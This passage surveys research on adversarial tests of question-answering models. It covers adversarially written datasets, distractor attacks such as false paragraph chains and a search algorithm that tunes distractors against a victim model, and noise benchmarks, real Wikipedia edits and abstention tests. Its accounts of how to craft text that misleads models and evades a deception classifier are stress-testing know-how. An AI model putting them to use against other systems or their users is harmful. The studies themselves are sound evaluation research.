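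The retraining experiment gives this objection some support, as does *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). In that paper's tests on AdversarialQA and a similar dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, writing items against a stronger model lowered every model's scores, but lowered that model's own score disproportionately. Bartolo and colleagues' results show a small effect of the same kind, which would make it unfair to rank BERT and RoBERTa only on the questions written against one of them. After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa led BERT by 65.1 to 62.2 on the questions written against BERT, but BERT led by 54.2 to 52.7 on those written against RoBERTa.

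But most of the difficulty is not specific to the model the questions were written against. Bartolo and colleagues trained new copies of BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD alone, and the two scored nearly the same on ordinary questions (86.9 and 86.3). On the questions written against RoBERTa, BERT scored 28.9 and RoBERTa 26.7, so they were almost as hard for BERT, even though the workers who wrote them had never tested them on it.

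*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) provides a second check with new questions. A RoBERTa model trained only on ordinary data scored 7.3 EM on questions that had fooled BERT and 32.7 on questions that other workers had written about the same collection of passages without trying to fool a model.

There is stronger evidence that these sets go out of date. RoBERTa, trained on all the sets together, scored 74.1 on the questions written against BiDAF, 4.4 points below the human score, but was 21 points below it on the questions written against RoBERTa.

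Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, measured ageing over a longer period, though their datasets mostly test general knowledge and fact-checking rather than reading a given passage. They collected answers from people and from ten language models, estimated each one's skill, and gave every question a score:

$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \delta}\,(1 + \kappa)$$

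Here $\mu$ is a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's. Disagreement among the best human answerers, $\delta$, lowers the score because it may mean the question is ambiguous. The last term, $\kappa$, raises the score for questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones. A negative score means models do better than people.

TrickMe, a set of quiz questions, had the highest score against the models of 2020 but fell sharply to 0.13 over the next four years. Two other sets, Bamboogle and FM2, have had negative scores since 2022. Sung and colleagues' own dataset, AdvQA, had the highest score in 2024 (0.31) and the smallest decline, but it was the newest, so models had had the least time to improve on it.

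### Training on questions written against a model

*Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the sentence-inference dataset mentioned above, reported that training on its data gave the best results of the time on existing benchmarks too. But comparing an adversarial dataset with an older one does not show whether any improvement came from having writers try to fool a model, because the writers, instructions and passages may also differ.

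Kaushik and colleagues dealt with this by assigning crowdworkers at random to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay, with a bonus of $0.15 for each question that fooled a model. In total, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions.

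For each passage, the team counted how many of the five questions written against BERT had fooled it. They then built three training sets with that number of questions per passage. One had the questions that fooled BERT, one had a random choice from all those written against BERT, and one had questions from the third group. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind:

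| Test set | Fooled BERT | Random, written against BERT | No model in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, against RoBERTa | 32.2 | 31.6 | 23.4 |
| AdversarialQA, against BERT | 42.5 | 43.6 | 32.1 |
| AdversarialQA, against BiDAF | 61.9 | 63.4 | 55.0 |
| DROP | 46.8 | 51.2 | 38.9 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 77.6 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| Natural Questions | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.7 |
| NewsQA | 50.7 | 56.1 | 61.9 |
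| TriviaQA | 45.9 | 52.5 | 58.3 |

Training on adversarial questions helped on the first four sets, which people had also written to fool models, but mostly hurt on the ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues tested 12 outside datasets in all. When they trained BERT, questions written without trying to fool a model gave significantly better results than adversarial questions on nine of them. Mixing ordinary training data with the adversarial questions reduced their disadvantage but did not remove it.

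This finding is broadly compatible with *Beat the AI*, though it seems less favorable. Bartolo and colleagues found in that paper that training on questions written against BiDAF did little harm on SQuAD, but that questions written against stronger models did more. Kaushik and colleagues' workers also faced models stronger than BiDAF.

The comparison between the two adversarial columns is more surprising, because questions that fooled BERT were usually worse for training than a random sample of all the questions written to fool it. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. Mistakes may also contribute, because selecting only the successful questions would favor those with wrong or disputable answers, and a model trained on them learns the errors.

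Writing questions against a model also changed what people asked about. The development set of questions that fooled BERT had 50 "when" questions, compared with 148 in the set written without a model. Workers could see which questions BERT answered easily and had a financial reason to avoid them. A model trained on questions collected this way gets few examples of a common question type.

### Machine-generated adversarial questions

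Collecting the questions for *Beat the AI* cost about $27,000, including training and checking. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo and colleagues used those questions to train a program to write many more. One model picks likely answers from a passage, and another, BART, writes a question for each. For a passage about the actors who played the Master in *Doctor Who*, BART trained on AdversarialQA wrote "Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm?"

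The generator sometimes wrote a question that did not fit its intended answer. In samples of 30, the researchers judged 77% of its questions valid when it was trained on AdversarialQA alone and 93% when 10,000 SQuAD questions were added. They then had six question-answering models answer each generated question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the researchers kept the question and its answer. If fewer did but at least two models agreed with one another, they replaced the answer with one based on the models' predictions. If no two models agreed, they discarded the question.

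This filter is almost the opposite of the selection in *Beat the AI*, because it favors questions on which models agree. The synthetic questions imitate the style of adversarial ones, but nobody selected them because a model failed them. On their own, they were a poor substitute for human-written questions. RoBERTa trained on 87,598 unfiltered synthetic questions scored 44.1 F1 on the questions written against BERT, compared with 65.3 when trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA.

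Combining synthetic and human-written questions worked much better. The researchers also had crowdworkers try to beat each finished model live, with five questions each, random assignment and an expert to check the wins. The first three columns are F1 scores on AdversarialQA:

| RoBERTa-large's training data | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | Live questions that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
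| SQuAD 1.1 | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same, plus 314,811 synthetic questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same, plus 1.5 million more on new passages | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Scores on the fixed tests poorly predicted how the models would do against live opponents. Adding AdversarialQA doubled the score on the hardest set but barely reduced how often workers fooled the model. Adding the synthetic questions raised that score by only 5 more points but halved the rate at which workers succeeded. Part of the gain from AdversarialQA on its own test questions may have come from the model learning their style, which would help less against new writers.

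### Language models as question writers

Language models can now write adversarial material from instructions alone. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) describes a prompt for a multi-document task. A language model writes a second question that resembles the original, then an answer that is similar in style to the original answer but shares none of its points. It spreads that answer over at least three extra documents. This is a more elaborate version of an AddSent distractor, using whole documents about a similar question instead of a single sentence.

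How hard generated questions are compared with human-written ones may depend partly on whether the people had to write questions that a model would fail. In the comparison by Gill and colleagues, the original DROP writers had to write questions that BiDAF could not answer, while GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement when it wrote its versions. The five language models tested averaged 60.7 F1 on the human-written DROP questions and 81.6 on the generated ones, a gap of almost 21 points. On CondaQA, for which Gill and colleagues mention no such requirement, the models averaged 74.1% accuracy on the human-written questions and 80.9% on the generated ones, a gap of about 7 points.

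So choosing questions that BiDAF failed may explain much of the difference on DROP, even though BiDAF was long out of date by then. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two datasets test different skills and use different scores. Gill and colleagues avoided this method because they shared Bowman and Dahl's doubts about it.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) tested people and language models against the same classifier, though on a task other than reading comprehension. Both rewrote statements to mislead a classifier that separates truthful statements from deceptive ones. Human rewrites lowered the classifier's AUC to 0.59, and language models' rewrites lowered it to 0.77. AUC is the chance that the classifier correctly ranks a random pair of one truthful and one deceptive statement, with 0.5 for guessing.

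People needed more attempts than the language models to reach their best result, 4.5 on average against 3.0, but they could make the classifier mistake truthful statements for deceptive ones as well as the reverse. After the language models rewrote the statements, the classifier recognized only 9% of the deceptive ones but still recognized 96% of the truthful ones. Perhaps the models' rewriting made the classifier more likely to label any statement truthful, whatever the instructions. These comparisons were exploratory. A similar experiment in which people and a current language model write reading-comprehension questions to defeat the same model would show whether people still have an advantage there.

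## Distractors in tests of large language models

Most of the models described so far were trained on SQuAD or a similar dataset before being tested on altered questions. Large language models usually are not, so they have one fewer way to score well without comprehension. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that "2" is the correct answer to most DROP questions that begin with "How many". A model trained on DROP can learn this annotation artefact, but a model that only receives DROP questions in a prompt has no chance to.

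A large language model may have been trained on the test it is given, since public datasets can end up in training text. The Wikipedia articles used in SQuAD almost certainly do. A model that has memorized an answer may ignore a distractor without comparing it with the question.

It is hard to tell from a score whether a model combined facts from the text, used a shortcut or already knew the answer. Bhuiya and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B, an open-weight language model, on HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-hop questions, which require facts from two different paragraphs. With one of the two paragraphs missing, the model still scored 44.2 F1, compared with 68.7 on a set with both paragraphs. They took this as evidence that the model uses shortcuts even without training on the dataset, but it may also have known some of the answers already.

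A second test suggests that large language models rely on shortcuts less than models trained on HotpotQA do. Bhuiya and colleagues split each question into its two parts and asked Llama-2-13B the parts separately. It got at least one part wrong for about a fifth of the questions it had answered correctly as a whole. The models trained on HotpotQA did so for close to half.

### False paragraphs

Jiang and Bansal (2019) had already extended the idea of AddSent to HotpotQA, where each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. Their attack, AddDoc, creates extra paragraphs that resemble the question by changing words in the correct answer and in the titles of those two paragraphs. It worked well against models trained on HotpotQA. When Bhuiya and colleagues tried 2,000 of its items on three language models, it did not lower their scores. F1 rose from 50.3 to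 51.7 for Llama-2-13B and from 53.9 to 54.6 for Llama-2-70B, and stayed at 58.0 for Mixtral.

Bhuiya and colleagues thought AddDoc's paragraphs were too isolated. Each one resembles the question, but none leads on to another paragraph, as the real ones do. They therefore wrote false paragraphs in pairs that form a complete path to a wrong answer:

1. Start from the question's two parts, which human annotators had already written out.
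2. Use grammatical rules to find a detail that can change, such as a name or an adjective, without changing the kind of thing the question asks for.
3. Replace the detail. GPT-4 invents a new name of the same type, or RoBERTa suggests a different word, and a filter rejects words too close in meaning to the original.
4. Have GPT-4 invent an answer to the altered first part and write a paragraph that supports it.
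5. Have GPT-4 write a second paragraph, which answers the second part of the question about the invented thing.

The false paragraphs take the place of two or four of the eight irrelevant ones, so the passage does not get longer.

One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. One real paragraph names the arena, the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, and the other gives its capacity, 3,677. The program changed "home" to "playoff", and GPT-4 then wrote that the team played its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena and that this arena holds 4,500 spectators. A model that ignores the difference between "home" and "playoff" can combine these two statements and answer 4,500 instead of 3,677.

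This change is subtler than AddSent's swap of NBC for ABC but less clean, because a playoff game can be a home game. Bhuiya and colleagues read all 132 items in which the program had changed an ordinary word and discarded 13 that contained a contradiction. They found no contradictions in a sample of 100 items with changed names. In one item from that sample, the question is about the remake of a 1983 game developed by Bally Midway, and the false paragraphs describe the remake of a 1983 game by Atari. GPT-4 named the invented creator of the Atari remake.

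The next table gives F1 scores. The last two columns show results for connected pairs, like the one about the Maple Leaf Arena, and for false paragraphs that come from different pairs and so do not lead to one another. Longformer is an encoder for long texts that was trained on HotpotQA.

| Model | Original | With false paragraphs | Points lost, connected | Points lost, unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
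| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15 | 7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 16 | 13 |
| Mixtral | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24 | 25 |
| Longformer | 82.1 | 62.2 | 18 | 23 |

A complete false path hurt the three open-weight language models more than loose paragraphs did. The difference was clearest for the smallest of them and slight for GPT-3.5, while Longformer did worse with the loose paragraphs. Longformer also lost more when all the false paragraphs answered the second part of the question, which made them look more like the sentence with the real answer. Bhuiya and colleagues concluded that Longformer, the trained model, was matching words, while the language models were following a chain of facts and missing a detail in it. The slight difference for GPT-3.5 does not fit this conclusion very well, though GPT-3.5 did lose less when the false paragraphs addressed only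 the second part.

GPT-4, the strongest model available to the researchers in 2024, was more robust. They tested it on 250 questions with connected paragraphs, some with two false paragraphs and some with four. Its F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two false paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. GPT-3.5 lost 35 points with four. GPT-4 had also written the false paragraphs, so a model can evidently be misled by distractors it wrote itself.

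The human control is weaker than Jia and Liang's. Five people answered 49 of the altered questions, seeing only the relevant sentences and choosing from four or five answers. They averaged 70.6%, or 84.6% under a voting rule, and some described finding the answer as "a bit tricky". Nobody answered the same questions without the false paragraphs, so we can't tell from the study how many points people lose to them, although Bhuiya and colleagues inferred that the paragraphs are not a problem for people.

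### Distractors found by search

The false paragraphs are written by the same procedure whatever model they are meant to mislead. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Distraction*, argue that fixed distractors have little effect on newer models, and they use a model's own mistakes to find better ones. An earlier draft, *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes the algorithm, which works on multiple-choice questions without passages, covering general knowledge, science and common sense. The distractor is extra text added within the question, and it must not change the correct option.

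One language model, the proxy, writes the distractors, and another, the victim, answers the questions. Sometimes the same model plays both parts.

1. A classifier discards questions that look too easy to disrupt.
2. For each wrong option, the proxy rewrites the question with added context meant to draw the victim towards that option.
3. A language model checks that the question still means the same thing. The program rejects versions that fail this check or exceed a length limit.
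4. The victim answers each remaining version several times. If it is wrong every time, the program saves that version.
5. Otherwise the program scores the version, and the proxy adds more context to whichever version has the highest score.

The score depends on $r$, the share of the victim's answers that were correct, and on how many rounds of rewriting the version has been through:

$$V = \frac{e^{2/r}}{\text{depth}}$$

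A version at depth 1 that the victim always answers correctly scores $e^2$, or about 7.4. A version at depth 2 that the victim answers correctly half the time scores $e^4/2$, or about 27.3, so the program works on the depth-2 version first. It stops exploring a branch when the victim always answers all the new versions correctly.

Huang and colleagues compared the search with three simpler methods on a sample of questions. One method just makes the question longer, another asks a model once for a distracting version, and the third, DyVal2, is an existing program for rewriting test questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the average covers seven models:

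| Version of the question | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 87.9 | 84.3 |
| Longer wording | 81.8 | 83.8 | 75.7 |
| Distractor from one request | 85.0 | 82.0 | 77.4 |
| DyVal2 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 69.1 |
| Distractor found by search | 39.0 | 49.5 | 32.3 |

The simpler methods lowered the models' scores by between 7 and 15 points on average, and the search lowered them by 52. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 38.4 points to the search; the 49.5 given in the draft as its loss is its remaining score.

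Like the questions in *Beat the AI*, these have already been failed by a model, so a low score for the victim is partly guaranteed. According to the draft, the algorithm also saves an original question, without a distractor, if the victim always gets it wrong. The scores of other models are therefore more informative. The drop in score varied widely between models and also depended on the subject. In a larger comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 53 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, but only 11 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

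Much of the search's success seems to come from making many attempts. With the full scoring formula, the search found, for 59% of questions, a version that the victim always answered incorrectly. When Huang and colleagues removed the victim's success rate from the formula, so that the search no longer favored promising versions, it still found such a version for 53% of questions.

GPT-4o-mini scored 18.5% on questions it had altered itself and 23.5% on questions altered by GPT-4o, a stronger model. Selection may explain the difference. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the distractors, the program also tested them on GPT-4o-mini and kept the versions it got wrong, which alone would make that set harder for it. Huang and colleagues instead suggest that a model is more aware of its own weaknesses.

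During the search, a language model judged whether the altered questions kept their original answers, so some of those answers may have changed. A similar automatic check proved unreliable in Rajeev and colleagues' search for triggers.

Telling the models to concentrate on the essential part of the question barely helped, changing accuracy by between −1.3 and +2.6 points. Huang and colleagues had more success with training. They used about 1,200 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and kept some for testing. Phi-3.5-mini, a small open-weight model, rose from 19.5% to 68.0% on the test questions, overtaking GPT-4o at 56.8%. Two other small models gained 18 and 23 points. The training and test distractors came from the same search, so these gains could be as narrow as those of the BiDAF model that Jia and Liang retrained on AddSent. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How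 Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, report that training with strong distractors also helped on problems unlike those in training.

### NoisyBench

Newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them an opportunity to compare a distractor with the question. In January 2026, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven such models on NoisyBench, a set of eleven existing tests with material added to the prompt. The tests cover questions about documents, mathematics and science, the use of software tools, and model behavior such as social bias. There are three kinds of distractor:

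- a random document on another subject
- a random conversation between a user and a chatbot
- a "hard negative", which a language model writes to resemble the question without helping to answer it

The closest tests to reading comprehension are MuSiQue and MultihopRAG, whose questions draw on several documents. These are the scores, in percent:

| Model | MuSiQue, no distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative | MultihopRAG, no distractor | Hard negative |
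|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 | 84.0 | 33.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 45.5 | 77.0 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 | 65.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 16.2 | 75.8 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek R1, 8B version | 60.0 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 8.1 | 73.0 | 26.0 |

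Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on the original questions but far from the most robust. On MuSiQue, unrelated text barely changed its score, but a hard negative lowered it by 50 points. Hard negatives lowered DeepSeek R1's score by 13 points and gpt-oss-120b's by 21, even though random documents lowered both models' scores more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Strong reasoning models from 2025 could still lose half their score or more when a prompt contained text written to resemble the question. Models released since then may do better.

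How harmful the hard negatives appear depends on what they contain. Lee and colleagues filtered out any that helped with the problem, which removed 2.7% of the data. This filter does not check whether a hard negative contradicts the correct answer, as AddSent's crowdworkers did. If some hard negatives contain a different answer to the original question, a model that repeats it is choosing between conflicting sources rather than misreading one of them.

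The most dramatic figure in the study needs some care. Lee and colleagues report that hard negatives lowered the average score of the smallest DeepSeek model by 80.6%. They averaged the eleven tests with the harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{11}{\sum_{i=1}^{11} 1/x_i}$$

which gives great weight to very low scores. The model scored 0.8 on one test of tool use, and that single score accounts for more than 70% of the sum in the denominator. With an ordinary average, its score falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or by 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reported fall of 38.3% becomes 29%.

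Lee and colleagues also write that random distractors alone can make models misbehave. They cite DeepSeek R1's drop from 93.0 to 33.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. In their table, however, 33.7 is the score with hard negatives, and a random document lowered the score only to 87.0.

Lee and colleagues grouped questions by how similar they were to their distractors and found that models reasoned longer but answered less accurately when the similarity was greater. Longer distractors did not make the models write more, so the extra reasoning seems to come from examining text that looks relevant. Giving the models tools, such as a document search and a calculator, raised their scores on clean prompts but lowered them on prompts with distractors, perhaps because the models relied too heavily on what the tools returned.

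#### Remedies

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on three of the smaller models. One was a prompt designed for working with long collections of documents. Another was supervised training on example answers to questions with distractors. They also used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and earns a reward for good ones. In the simpler version, the reward depended only on the final answer. In the other, called RARE, the model could earn an extra reward by marking the helpful part of the prompt in its reasoning, and a second model checked the marked text against a reference. These are the MuSiQue scores with hard negatives:

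| Model | Untrained | New prompt | Supervised training | Reward for answer | With RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.5 | 22.0 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek R1, 8B version | 8.1 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 46.5 | 52.5 | 22.9 | 50.3 | 51.9 |

Across all eleven tests, RARE gave the best average with hard negatives for each model, so Lee and colleagues recommend it. But on MuSiQue, rewarding the answer alone worked better for two of the three models, and the new prompt worked best for the third. Supervised training lowered all three scores, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting skills it already had. Even the best result for Qwen3-4B was far below the roughly 70% it scored without distractors.

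The untrained score for Qwen3-30B is also more than twice the 22.2 in the main results, possibly because the comparison used a different release of the model. The difference is much larger than the effect of any successful remedy on that model.

Another approach is to keep distractors out of the prompt. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2026) describes a retriever (the component that selects documents for a language model) that learns to avoid passages likely to distract the model. On six knowledge tests, this gave better results than supplying long contexts and used less text. The approach helps only where a system can choose what the model reads.

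### Edits that people really made

All the attacks described so far use text that an experimenter or a program added to a test. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) instead used edits that people had made to Wikipedia for their own reasons. Many reading tests take their passages from Wikipedia, which keeps every past version of its articles. A program found each test passage in an article's history and replaced it with the next version, which could contain a correction, an added detail or vandalism. The questions stayed the same, and the program kept an edited passage only if it still contained the reference answers to at least one of them.

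These edits had very little effect on ordinary encoders. Wu and colleagues tested sixteen, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and their F1 fell by at most 1.0% on SQuAD 1.1 and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0, relative to their scores on the original passages. A single AddSent distractor lowers such models' F1 by tens of points, so scores under attack poorly predict how often ordinary editing will cause errors.

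The purpose of an edit had little to do with whether a model failed. Copy-editing caused failures, and vandalism sometimes helped a model find the answer. The location of the edit mattered more. The sentence with the answer was unchanged for 34.5% of the answerable questions where at least one encoder had gone from right to wrong, compared with 71.5% of those where all the encoders stayed right.

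To test language models, Wu and colleagues selected passages on which encoders had failed after the edit. They counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer. On the 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 87.6% to 73.9%. On 442 questions from SQuAD 2.0, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 75.1%. They conclude that the encoders' errors carry over to language models.

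Faulty items could account for much of these losses. In a sample of 210 edited passages on which an encoder had failed, people could still find the correct answer in only 86%. If the selected sets contain a similar share of faulty items, these could explain all of GPT-4o's 7-point loss. Llama-3.1-8B's loss of about 14 points would be harder to explain this way, because the model would have to answer almost every faulty item correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it.

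Wu and colleagues also applied real edits to seven other datasets without selecting for failure, and tested 13 open-weight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. These are the average relative falls:

| Dataset | Average fall |
|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 3.9% |
| HotpotQA | 4.7% |
| TyDi QA, English | 8.6% |
| AdversarialQA, against BiDAF | 11.0% |
| AdversarialQA, against RoBERTa | 11.1% |
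| AdversarialQA, against BERT | 12.7% |
| DROP | 22.2% |

The large fall on DROP may come from faulty edits rather than a failure of reading. Many DROP answers come from counting or arithmetic, so changing one figure in the passage can change the correct answer. The program can miss this because it checks only that the old answer still appears somewhere in the text, as a small number such as "3" often will.

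#### From synthetic edits to real ones

Robustness to artificial edits carried over to real ones, at least for encoders. Wu and colleagues retrained several encoders with 13 kinds of automatic edit to letters and words, then tested them on the selected SQuAD passages. Many of these edits helped, and some helped more than training on real Wikipedia edits. Earlier work on machine translation had not found this kind of transfer. But the automatic edits made only small changes to the text, so the result does not show that training on AddSent's distractors or false paragraphs would help on edited articles.

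A model's score can also fall less under attack because the model has become worse on unedited text. After training on real edits, the relative drop in F1 for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, shrank from 32% to 18% on the selected SQuAD 1.1 questions. Its F1 rose by 4.3 points on the edited passages but fell by 7.0 on the originals, so most of the narrower gap came from doing worse on unedited text. DeBERTa-large improved more convincingly, gaining 3.1 points on the edited passages and losing 0.7 on the originals.

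### The same question in several forms

A model can also fail without a distractor because it does not answer the same kind of question correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google test from November 2026, measures this inconsistency with 544 prompts that people find easy. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes 136 families of four prompts, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as the wording, objects or layout. Many prompts include a picture, such as one that asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front have no steam rising from them.

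*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family of prompts, those five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Each of the five succeeded on at least some tries in every family, so their failures were lapses on tasks they could do.

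Much of this drop probably comes from the same effect that lowered human scores under AddSent, which counted the worst of several attempts. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. Part of a small drop under a distractor can therefore be ordinary error, unless the experimenter repeats the original question as often as the altered one.

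The exam's results are more informative about pictures than about passages, and the exam does not test distractors. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual prompts than with text. Weaker models were far less consistent. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding on a family at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

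## Whether language models notice swapped facts and missing answers

A distractor leaves the correct answer in the passage, so a language model can succeed by ignoring the added text. That strategy fails if the passage never contained the answer, or if someone has replaced the answer with another name. If the answer is missing, the model should abstain. If it has been replaced, whether the model should follow the passage or reject it depends on what the experimenter wants to measure.

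### Abstaining when the answer is missing

Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Question*, compared six prompted language models with three smaller models fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0. The prompt contained one worked example. It told the language models to decide first whether the passage answered the question, and to reply "unanswerable" if it did not. The last column shows how often each model abstained on an unanswerable question:

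| Model | Overall F1 | F1 on answerable questions | Unanswerable questions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 82.4 | 81.4 | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7 | 65.8 | 81.6% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 70.2 | 68.1 | 72.2% |
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 66.0 | 72.4 | 59.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.6 | 70.0 | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 | 74.2 | 31.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.1 | 59.4 | 40.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 80.8 | 13.7% |
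| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.3 | 55.3 | 1.3% |

A program that always abstained would score 50.1 overall, the same as Llama-2-7B and more than Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B did almost as well as RoBERTa on answerable questions, but its overall score was low because it rarely abstained.

The language models' detection rates are best read as minimums, because the scoring script counts an explanation as an answer, and Fischer and colleagues found that the Llama models sometimes explained why a question was unanswerable instead of giving the one-word reply. Exact-match scoring also penalized extra words. On answerable questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored only 32.6 on exact match but 65.8 on F1, so it often gave the right words with extra ones around them.

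They are also out of date. In Sekharan and colleagues' 2026 test, which used a different prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 abstained on 91.5% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, compared with 49.1% for GPT-4 Turbo here.

#### What a combined score hides

On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, two models can earn the same overall score even if one abstains far more often. A model that attempts every answerable question with an average F1 of 90 and detects 50% of the unanswerable ones would score 70. A second model that also averages 90 on the answerable questions it attempts, but attempts only 60% of them and detects 86% of the unanswerable ones, would score 70 too.

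*Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) tested systems that receive five retrieved documents with each question. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, 34 of the 187 items were answerable, so a system that always abstained would have been right on 153. Counting both correct answers and proper abstentions, a Llama model fine-tuned to abstain was right on 149 items and the paper's own system on 148. But the fine-tuned model attempted only 2 of the 34 answerable questions, while the paper's system attempted 23.

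Without fine-tuning, the models had the opposite fault. Won and colleagues used Llama-3-8B for general questions and similar models adapted to medicine or astronomy for specialist ones. The following rates come from working backwards from their published scores and counts:

| Questions | Abstained when no document had the answer | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with Google results | 8% | 0% |
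| RealtimeQA | 24% | 0% |
| AstroQA (astronomy) | 48% | 17% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 51% | 3% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 70% | 7% |

The models may have abstained less on general questions because they could often answer from memory. The documents also differed, with short web results for the first two sets and scientific abstracts for the other three.

#### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention. It combines 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and tests 20 language models. Reasons to abstain include a false premise, an unknown answer and a context that lacks a key detail. A separate language model judged whether each response abstained, agreeing with human annotators 88% of the time. Unlike Fischer and colleagues' script, it could count an explanation or an expression of doubt as abstaining.

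Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Enlarging Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed average recall.

They focused on recall because precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, was generally high. But a model can have high precision and still abstain too often if most questions are unanswerable. Suppose a model abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones. With 500 of each, its precision is 80%. With 900 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, its precision rises to 97%, even though it abstains on answerable questions just as often.

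Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason at greater length raised its accuracy on answerable problems but left abstention unchanged or lowered it. These averages cover many kinds of question, and only some of the datasets supply a passage, so they are weak evidence about reading comprehension.

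For three datasets of mathematics and science problems, a program deleted everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing details and gave a definite answer. This is surprising, because an item with most of the problem missing should be even easier to recognise than a rule-based swap.

The models may have noticed the gap anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Counting abstentions can therefore understate what a model has recognised. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without significantly reducing precision, which suggests that the failure to abstain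 is partly due to models' default behaviour.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a 3-billion-parameter model for justified abstention and useful clarification, which made it competitive with much larger models. Among the models without this training, those with stronger reasoning were not consistently better at abstaining.

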